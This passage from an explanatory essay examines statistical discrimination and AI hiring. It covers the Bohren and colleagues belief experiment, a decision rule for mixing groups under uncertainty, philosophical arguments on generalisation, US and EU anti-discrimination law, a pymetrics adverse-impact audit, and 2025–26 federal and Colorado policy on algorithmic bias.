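| Low opinion of Wekis | 30 | 60 | 67.5 |
| Some of both | 45 | 63 | 67.5 |

Each applicant gets the same answer from all three employers. The employer with the low opinion of Wekis is right if they really average 30 and wrong if they average 50, but its decisions are the same in both cases.

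Researchers often try to find out why an employer treats groups differently by measuring how productive the groups really are. If Wekis average 45, researchers who assume the employer knows this will calculate that the employer holds Wekis to a standard of 63, and conclude that the employer is prejudiced. But the employer might instead hold everyone to a standard of 60 and wrongly believe that Wekis average 30. Measuring true productivity therefore identifies the employer's reason only if the employer's beliefs are accurate, and researchers don't know whether they are.

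Bohren and colleagues demonstrated the problem in an online experiment. They had 589 people in the United States and India answer 50 maths questions, then asked 577 others to act as employers. Each employer saw 20 worker profiles and offered a wage for each. The profiles gave the worker's country, gender and age, along with details such as a favourite film. An employer who hired a worker earned one cent for each of the worker's correct answers, so wages in cents can be compared directly with scores.

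| Average difference | Wage offers | True scores | Employers' beliefs about scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indians compared with Americans | +2.14 | −0.65 | +2.72 |
| Men compared with women | +1.05 | +3.32 | +1.89 |

Employers' mistaken beliefs seem to explain wage offers that look like prejudice when compared only with true scores. Americans received lower offers than Indians despite scoring slightly better, but employers had expected Indians to do much better. That expected gap was even larger than the wage gap, so if employers had any prejudice about nationality, it was against Indians. Employers also appeared to favour women, whose offers were closer to men's than their scores were, but most of this is explained by employers underestimating the gap in scores.

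Asking people for their beliefs could fail if they make up beliefs to justify what they have already done. The researchers therefore paid half of the employers for accurate answers, but this made almost no difference. They also told all the employers each group's true average and had them make ten more offers. The information should change the offers of employers who held mistaken beliefs, but not of those who simply dislike a group. The advantage for Indians fell by half, from 2.14 cents to 1.07.

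The gap between men and women instead grew from 1.05 cents to about 1.69, because the employers learned that the true difference was larger than they had thought. Accurate information can therefore increase discrimination as well as reduce it.

The paper's 2025 published version lists a third method, varying how much employers know about each applicant. Bohren and colleagues reason that more evidence about individuals makes beliefs about their group matter less but doesn't change prejudice. In the example above, Wekis need 5 points more than Tufas. If each applicant took the test twice, employers would give the averaged score a weight of 0.89. The prejudiced employer would still demand 4.5 extra points from Wekis, but the employer with the low opinion of Wekis would demand only 2.5.

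An auditor could use all of these methods on a language model, for instance to find out what explains the hiring choices that Wang, Shen and Thaler studied. The auditor could ask a model to estimate each group's success rate, then tell it that the rates are equal and see whether its choices change. If it still favoured one group, a belief about success rates would be an unlikely reason. Whether its choices change would be stronger evidence than its answers, because a model's stated beliefs may not drive its choices.

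Testing whether a group difference is real requires trustworthy outcomes to compare beliefs with. Bohren and colleagues cite research showing that police officers are more likely to understate a white driver's recorded speed than a minority driver's. Using those records to correct officers' beliefs about who drives fastest would reinforce the officers' own bias.

### Deciding without knowing

The consultant has to fill the next vacancy even if it can't tell whether the difference is real. By the rule given earlier, it should mix the villages when q × L is less than (1 − q) × V. Here q is the chance that the difference is real, L is the number of good hires that mixing would lose if it is, and V is the number of good hires the town would give up to avoid sorting identical villages.

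Suppose forty vacancies for doctors are open to Tufas and Wekis. The consultant knows that 90% of Tufas succeed. It thinks Wekis succeed either 90% or 75% of the time, and at first considers both rates equally likely. If the gap is real, an even mix loses three good hires, so L is 3. With V at 6, the threshold for q is again 67%.

It now looks at the records of 20 Weki doctors. Each record of a success is 0.75/0.9 times as likely if the gap is real, and each record of a failure is 0.25/0.1 times as likely. With 16 successes and 4 failures, the odds of a real gap are

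(0.75 / 0.9)¹⁶ × (0.25 / 0.1)⁴ = 2.1 to 1

or 68%. Changing one success to a failure triples the odds. The last column of the next table adds the possibility that Wekis are just as good as Tufas but supervisors mark one in six of their successes as failures. There, the consultant starts by giving all three possibilities the same chance.

| Recorded successes among 20 Wekis | Chance of a real gap, if marking is certainly fair | Chance of a real gap, if marking may be biased |
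|---|---|---|
| 18 | 19% | 16% |
| 17 | 41% | 29% |
| 16 | 68% | 40% |
| 15 | 86% | 46% |
| 14 | 95% | 49% |

If the marking is certain to be fair, the consultant should mix the villages after 17 successes but stop hiring Wekis after 16, so one disputed mark could change the decision. The consultant needs far less evidence than a conventional test requires, because they only have to choose the better bet.

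If marking may be biased, q can never rise above 50%, because a biased supervisor and a real gap could produce the same records. The consultant should keep mixing no matter how many Wekis it hires, unless it finds another kind of evidence. With 16 successes, mixing has an expected loss of 0.40 × 3, or about 1.2 good hires over the forty vacancies. Blind marking that settled the question could reduce the expected loss by up to that amount.

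The threshold for q is higher if the consultant may match villages to the wrong jobs, as the models in Wu and colleagues' test did. Sorting people by the models' answers after forty hires would have gained only about 0.2 good hires per forty over an even mix, compared with 3 for perfect matching. Using 0.2 for L raises the threshold from 67% to 97%, so a system that matches this poorly should mix the villages even if they almost certainly differ.

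Some of these inputs are matters of fact, and others depend on what the town cares about.

| Input | Fact or value? | How to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that the difference is real (q) | Fact | Past results, blind marking and trial hires, plus a starting assumption where the records fit several explanations |
| Good hires that sorting would gain (L) | Fact | The size of the gap, the number of vacancies and how well the system knows the right matches |
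| Harm of sorting groups that are alike (V) | Mostly value | Evidence can show who loses which jobs and for how long, but not how many good hires it is worth giving up to prevent this |
| What counts as a good hire | Value | The employer or the public has to choose, for instance between speed and care |

People who agree on every fact can therefore still disagree about what to do. If L is 3, someone who would give up one good hire to avoid sorting identical villages (V = 1) should mix villages only while q is below 25%, while someone who would give up twenty (V = 20) should mix them until q reaches 87%. If q is 40%, the first person would sort and the second would mix, and no further evidence about the Wekis would show which V is right.

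The form of the rule also reflects a value judgement, because it assigns no harm to sorting when the difference is real. A Weki who would have made a good doctor, but who loses the job because other Wekis fail more often, might disagree.

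## May a decision-maker act on a real group difference?

Suppose blind marking has shown that 90% of the town's Tufa doctors succeed but only 75% of its Weki doctors do. A hospital that fills 100 posts with Tufas can expect ten failures, and one that fills them with Wekis can expect 25. But of every 100 Wekis the hospital turns away, 75 would have done the job well, and it rejects them because the other 25 would have failed. Philosophers and courts have disagreed about whether the hospital may use these figures, even if they are accurate.

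### In defence of sound generalisations

Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, defended decisions of this kind in *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003). His main argument is that every decision requires generalising. American airlines at the time had to retire their pilots at 60, although many pilots of 61 were fit to fly. Replacing the age limit with a medical test would still mean generalising, this time from other people with the same test result, and some pilots who failed would have flown safely. Misjudging some people therefore isn't enough to condemn a rule. It should be judged by whether the trait it uses really makes the outcome more likely, and whether another rule would make fewer mistakes.

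Schauer thought that decision-makers should be barred from using some generalisations even when they are sound. People tend to give race and sex more weight than the evidence supports, so banning the use of these traits may lead to more accurate decisions than telling people to use them correctly. This argument seems weaker for a program, which can give a group average exactly the weight that Phelps's formula assigns to it. But the language models in the hiring game treated identical villages differently after a few lucky hires, so programs can overuse group membership too.

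### Being judged as an individual

The Weki applicant might object that the hospital should treat her as an individual. In *"We Are All Different"* (2011), the philosopher Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen argues that employers treat someone as an individual if they use all the relevant information they can reasonably get, which can include her group. A consultant who knows only the applicants' villages does nothing wrong by this standard, but a hospital violates it if it could easily test its applicants and doesn't.

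In *Discrimination and Disrespect* (2015), Benjamin Eidelson argues that people shape their own lives through their choices, and that respecting them means giving proper weight to what they have chosen to do. A hospital that looks only at the village ignores a Weki's six years of medical training.

Even this view doesn't clearly rule out using group averages. In the earlier example of Phelps's formula, an applicant from the group that averages 50 would need a score of nearly 77 to match someone who scores 70 and comes from the group that averages 60. The employer gives the test more weight than the group average, but the applicant from the lower-scoring group still has to score almost seven points higher because of other people's results.

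### Where the average comes from

Wekis may fail more often because their village hasn't had a decent school for fifty years. Deborah Hellman argues in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice* (2018) that people have a reason not to make an earlier wrong worse by using its effects to justify further harm. One of her examples is a life insurer that charges victims of domestic violence more. The victims really are more likely to die, and the insurer didn't abuse them, but the higher price adds to the harm their abusers did.

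Lippert-Rasmussen argues that statistics about groups often describe how people choose to act, so anyone who relies on these statistics should first ask whether they could and should be different. In Coate and Loury's model, employers are right to distrust minority workers with unclear test results, but only because that distrust has made training less worthwhile for minority workers.

A defender of accuracy can answer that a hospital can't build schools, and that if it hires weaker doctors, patients will suffer for an injustice they may have had no part in. This argument is good for a single hospital but less convincing for a government, or for a company whose software advises thousands of employers, because their decisions affect what the next generation finds worth learning. Some differences have harmless causes. The port's harbour people are better interpreters because they grew up among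 foreign sailors, and using that difference doesn't add to an earlier injustice.

Rima Basu thinks that a belief can wrong someone even if nobody acts on it. In her work on racist beliefs, she discusses a waiter who knows that Black diners tip less on average and concludes that the Black man at his table will tip badly. One defence of her view is moral encroachment, the idea that people need more evidence for a belief when holding it could wrong someone. The consultant's decision rule already works like this for actions, since the consultant must be more certain before it sorts identical villages when V, the value of not sorting them, is larger. Basu's claim is more controversial because it applies to beliefs, and critics reply that only evidence should determine what people believe.

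### The cost of ignoring a base rate

In *On the Epistemic Costs of Implicit Bias* (2011), Tamar Szabó Gendler describes what people lose by refusing to use information about group differences. She discusses an experiment by Philip Tetlock and colleagues in which people played insurance executives. Many were willing to charge more in riskier neighbourhoods, but refused once they learned that those neighbourhoods were mostly Black. Gendler concludes that in a society with deep racial inequality, people either ignore relevant information or let it influence them in ways they reject.

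In *Dissolving the Epistemic/Ethical Dilemma over Implicit Bias* (2017), Katherine Puddifoot replies that automatic stereotyping often makes people less accurate, even when the stereotype reflects a real difference. It can distort what they notice and remember about a person. A supervisor who expects a Weki to fail may read an ambiguous note as a mistake. Her argument draws on research on human psychology, so it may not apply to a program that computes a weighted average.

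Another reply is that people can know a base rate without using it in every decision. The town could use the 75% figure when deciding where to open a medical school, but not when hiring. American employment law often requires something similar.

### True averages in court

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employers from treating people worse because of their race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Lawyers call this disparate treatment, and it can be illegal even when the employer's beliefs about a group are accurate.

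The leading case is *Los Angeles Department of Water and Power v. Manhart* (1978). The department paid retired men and women the same monthly pension, but because women live longer on average, it deducted 14.84% more from female employees' pay. The Supreme Court accepted that the difference was real and still ruled against the department. "Even a true generalization about the class", Justice Stevens wrote, does not justify disadvantaging an individual to whom it doesn't apply. The many women who die young had also paid the higher contributions. The Court added that actuaries could also find racial differences in life expectancy, but that Title VII could not reasonably be read to allow lower take-home pay on that basis.

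Chief Justice Burger, who dissented in part, objected that nobody can know which women will die young, so a pension fund has to rely on averages. Lippert-Rasmussen's standard seems to support him, because the department had no better information. The ruling makes more sense as a decision about sharing risk. The Court pointed out that healthy workers already subsidise the medical costs of sick ones, and that nobody considers this unfair.

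The main exception in Title VII is narrow. Employers may insist on a particular sex, religion or national origin if it is a bona fide occupational qualification, meaning the business reasonably needs it to operate normally. In *Johnson Controls* (1991), the Supreme Court ruled that a battery maker could not bar fertile women from working with lead, even though lead can harm a foetus. Congress left race out of this exception, so evidence about success rates can't justify reserving a job for one race.

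Europe had a similar dispute over insurance. A 2004 directive required insurers to treat men and women equally, but let countries allow different premiums if accurate statistics supported them. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the EU's Court of Justice struck down this exemption because it had no end date and so could have delayed equal treatment indefinitely. Since 21 December 2012, insurers have had to ignore sex when they price new contracts. The European Commission's guidelines still let them use genuine risk factors that correlate with sex, such as the size of a car's engine. Some of the old price difference can therefore remain, just as a hiring program may still favour one group after its developer removes the group label.

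### When a neutral test has unequal results

American law deals with such cases through disparate impact, which covers practices that look neutral but disadvantage a group. The Supreme Court first recognised it in *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971). The company required a high school diploma and certain test scores for its better jobs. These requirements excluded far more Black applicants than white ones, and the company couldn't show that they were related to job performance.

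To win a case, applicants must first show that a particular practice causes a substantial gap between groups. The employer must then show that the practice is related to the job and necessary for the business. If the employer does so, the applicants can still win by showing that it refused an alternative that would meet its needs and produce a smaller gap.

For the first stage, federal guidelines use the four-fifths rule as a rough test. Under this rule, a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate is evidence of adverse impact. If an employer selects 60% of men and 45% of women, the ratio is 75%, which is below the threshold.

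These rules also determine who bears the risk when nobody knows whether a group difference is real. Once applicants have shown a large enough gap, the employer has to justify its test. Applicants don't have to prove that their group is equally good at the job. Even a test that measures a real difference can be illegal if the employer refuses an equally useful one with a smaller gap.

### Why a diversity bonus can be illegal

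If the town's villages were races, a diversity bonus could itself be disparate treatment. It might give a Weki an extra point for being a Weki, so that a Tufa with the same prospects loses the job.

Title VII protects the Tufa too, as the Supreme Court confirmed in *Ames v. Ohio Department of Youth Services* (2025). Marlean Ames, a heterosexual woman, alleged that her employer had denied her a promotion and given it to a lesbian colleague, then demoted her and given her old job to a gay man. Because she belonged to a majority group, the lower courts also required her to show "background circumstances" suggesting that her employer was the unusual kind that discriminates against the majority. The Supreme Court unanimously rejected this requirement and sent the case back. People from majority groups who challenge a diversity programme now face the same standard as everyone else, though the Court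 did not rule on such programmes.

A 1991 amendment to Title VII is a more direct obstacle, because it forbids employers to adjust scores on employment tests, or use different cut-offs, because of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. Congress was responding to government employment offices that had ranked applicants only against others of their own race. A hiring model's score probably counts as a test, in which case an employer could not use separate thresholds like those that Rodolfa and colleagues tested for public programmes.

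Courts have upheld some preferences. In *Johnson v. Transportation Agency* (1987), a California county promoted Diane Joyce to road dispatcher over Paul Johnson, who had scored 75 to her 73 in an interview. None of the 238 jobs in the same category had gone to a woman. The Supreme Court upheld the promotion because the county's plan was flexible and aimed to correct an imbalance rather than to maintain a fixed share. *Ames* did not overrule *Johnson*.

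The timing of a correction can also matter. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam because too few Black candidates had done well. The Court held that this was illegal, but added that employers may consider fairness to all groups while designing a test. A developer who tries to make a model fair before anyone applies is therefore probably safer legally than one who adds points to a Weki's score afterwards.

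The next table applies these rules to the town.

| Practice, if the villages were races | Likely result under Title VII |
|---|---|
| Hiring only Tufas as doctors because more of them succeed | Illegal, even if the figures are correct |
| Using a test that ignores village but that far fewer Wekis pass | Legal if the job requires what it measures and the employer has not refused an equally useful test with a smaller gap |
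| Giving extra points for choosing a Weki | Probably illegal, except perhaps in a temporary plan to open up a job that has excluded Wekis |
| Giving extra points for any unusual background, without using village | Probably legal, unless the aim is to favour a race |

### An audit of four million applications

*Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) applied the four-fifths rule to a hiring system in use. The researchers analysed 4,197,168 applications from about 3.4 million people to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between December 2018 and December 2022. All the employers used software from pymetrics, which gave the researchers its data but could not veto their findings.

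Applicants played 12 or 16 online games intended to measure traits such as altruism, planning and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the gameplay of at least 50 current employees in the role from that of random people in its database. The model gave each applicant a score between 0 and 1 and recommended those who scored above 0.5, on average about 58% of applicants. Employers probably rejected most of the others without looking at their applications. The games did not overtly refer to race, and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model.

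The researchers first calculated how often the models recommended each group across all positions. They then examined each position separately, leaving out those where fewer than 30 applicants had stated their race. They counted adverse impact only if a group's recommendation rate was below 80% of the highest group's and the gap was statistically significant after correcting for the number of positions tested.

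| | Black | Asian | Hispanic | White |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended, all positions together | 52.5% | 53.3% | 56.8% | 58.3% |
| Ratio to the White rate | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 1 |
| Positions with adverse impact on the group | 10.6% | 5.3% | 0.8% | 0.5% |

When all positions are combined, every group passes the four-fifths rule easily. But 26% of applications from Black people and 15% of those from Asian people went to positions with adverse impact on their group. If the models for those positions had recommended these applicants at the same rate as applicants from the most favoured group, 11,513 more applications from Black people and 29,320 more from Asian people would have gone forward.

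Researchers from pymetrics had earlier found no problem because they looked only at combined figures. Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* explains how this can hide discrimination, using the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. Suppose 100 Black and 100 white people apply for each kind of job. The tool recommends 30 Black and 60 white applicants for finance, and 70 Black and 40 white applicants for the warehouse. That makes 100 recommendations for each group, so the combined ratio of Black to white recommendations is 1, even though the ratio in finance is 0.5.

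Gaps that favour different groups may not be the main explanation here, since very few positions had adverse impact on white applicants. Dilution is enough to hide the problem, because the 11,513 missing recommendations amount to about seven percentage points when spread over the roughly 155,000 applications from Black people. With a recommendation rate of 58.3% for white applicants, the four-fifths rule flags only gaps of almost twelve points or more.

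Grouping similar jobs also hid the problem. When the researchers combined positions into broad occupations, only architecture and engineering still failed the four-fifths rule, with ratios of 0.65 for Black applicants and 0.79 for Asian applicants. New York City requires audits of hiring software, but its guidance appears to call for merging data from different positions and even different employers. Bommasani and colleagues recommend measuring adverse impact for each position instead.

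The audit doesn't show that the models or the employers broke the law. The researchers had no independent measure of how good the applicants were, and could not tell whether a less discriminatory model would have worked as well. About 60% of applicants did not state their race. The researchers also don't know what caused the gaps, according to Stanford University's *AI hiring tools show racial bias*. One possible cause is that the models learned from current employees. Unless an employer picked its best performers as examples, its model learned to identify people like those who now hold the job, whether or not they do it well.

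The study also found that the same people kept getting rejected. Among applicants to ten positions, the models rejected 4% every time. If each decision had been independent, with the average rejection rate of 42%, this would have happened to only about one person in 6,000. This weakens a common defence of generalisations, that a person misjudged by one employer can try another. If employers buy their models from the same company, the next employer may make the same mistake.

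### The federal campaign against bias rules

In April 2025, President Trump ordered federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules (*Restoring Equality of Opportunity and Meritocracy*). An executive order can't repeal those rules for employment, because Congress wrote them into Title VII in 1991. Applicants can still sue, but they can expect less help from the government.

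The July 2025 order against "woke AI", which cited Gemini's pictures, requires the models that federal agencies buy to be truthful. It doesn't cover the software that private employers use.

A third order, in December 2025, targeted state AI laws. Colorado Politics' *Trump targets Colorado AI law with executive order* (2025) quotes the order's claim that Colorado's ban on algorithmic discrimination "may even force AI models to produce false results" to avoid unequal effects on protected groups. The order set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. It also told the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices deceptive business practices, to explain when federal law overrides state laws that require AI models to alter truthful outputs.

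The result was the FTC's *Policy Statement Concerning the Suppression of Accuracy in Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026), proposed in July. According to the law firm Spencer Fane, the FTC argues that companies have promised customers the most accurate answers possible and break that promise if they secretly build in goals such as equity. Complying with a state law would be no defence. The comment period closed on 31 July, and the agency appears not to have issued a final version by early December. Even a final statement would only set out how the agency reads the law, and courts could disagree.

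### What remains of Colorado's law

Colorado's original act, passed in 2024, would have required companies to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination, but it never took effect. Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, with support from the Justice Department, according to the Denver newspaper Westword. *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that a federal court temporarily stopped enforcement of the act on 27 April 2026.

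On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement that dropped the duty to prevent discrimination, according to DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026). The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026) covers automated systems that materially influence decisions about jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and government services. It has three main requirements for the companies that use them:

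- They must tell people that they use such a system.
- Within 30 days of a decision that harms someone, they must explain the system's role in plain language.
- On request, they must give that person a way to correct wrong data and, where commercially reasonable, a review by a human who has the authority to change the decision.

A Weki in Colorado could use these rights to correct a mistake in her employment history, but not the company's prediction that she would fail, because the right to correction excludes predictions and scores. The act also doesn't require anyone to compare results between groups, so it wouldn't reveal the kind of gap the pymetrics audit found. Companies can still be liable for discrimination under the state's older laws, and using an automated system is not a defense.

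The act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, a date Zweifel-Keegan (2026) confirmed on 20 November in *A view from DC*. The detailed rules were still in draft in October. Colorado's attorney general has said that he will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, criticises this promise on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce because it isn't binding.

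The FTC's proposal also targets Colorado's revised AI act, according to Spencer Fane. The FTC's objection is hard to reconcile with the act's text, which doesn't tell companies to change any output. The best argument for the objection is that companies might change outputs anyway for fear of lawsuits under Colorado's older discrimination laws, but those laws would apply even if the state had no AI act.

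### Does correcting bias make a system less truthful?

The FTC's argument is strongest when a system's output is a factual statement. If 75% of Wekis succeed and a developer changes the reported rate to 90% so that the villages look equal, the output is false. A customer who didn't know about the change would have good reason to complain.

A hiring decision is an action rather than a statement. The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU, 2026) told the FTC that discrimination is conduct, so a law against it doesn't restrict truthful speech. *Manhart* supports this distinction. The Los Angeles pension department could still say that women live longer, and its actuaries could still use that fact to calculate how much money the fund needed. It only had to stop charging women more. An employer can likewise keep an accurate estimate of each group's success rate without using it in hiring decisions.

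Other critics question whether the outputs that developers change were truthful to begin with. Three digital rights groups, Public Knowledge, Fight for the Future, and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (2026), argue that no model has an unaltered, truthful state to return to. Beaudet, writing for the Digital Chamber, an industry group, similarly notes that outputs already reflect the training data and designers' choices. He adds that facial recognition needs fine-tuning to work equally well on Black and white faces, a correction that makes the system more accurate. The Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law (2026) cites an image generator that showed some groups less often than they appear in the actual workforce.

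These examples show that correcting bias can make outputs more truthful, but not that it always does. The National Consumer Law Center's *Proposed Policy Would Create Confusion and Reduce Compliance with Antidiscrimination Laws* rejects what it describes as the FTC's view that any attempt to address bias makes a system less accurate. That view is too general, because in the earlier example of supervisors who marked down group B's good work, a fairness constraint made hiring more accurate. The same constraint would have made hiring less accurate if the supervisors' records had been correct.

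A company that told employers about a diversity bonus in its software would have a good defence against a charge of deception, because the FTC's theory concerns undisclosed goals, as the law firm Arnold & Porter (2026) explains. But an employer that used the bonus to favour applicants by race could still be violating Title VII.
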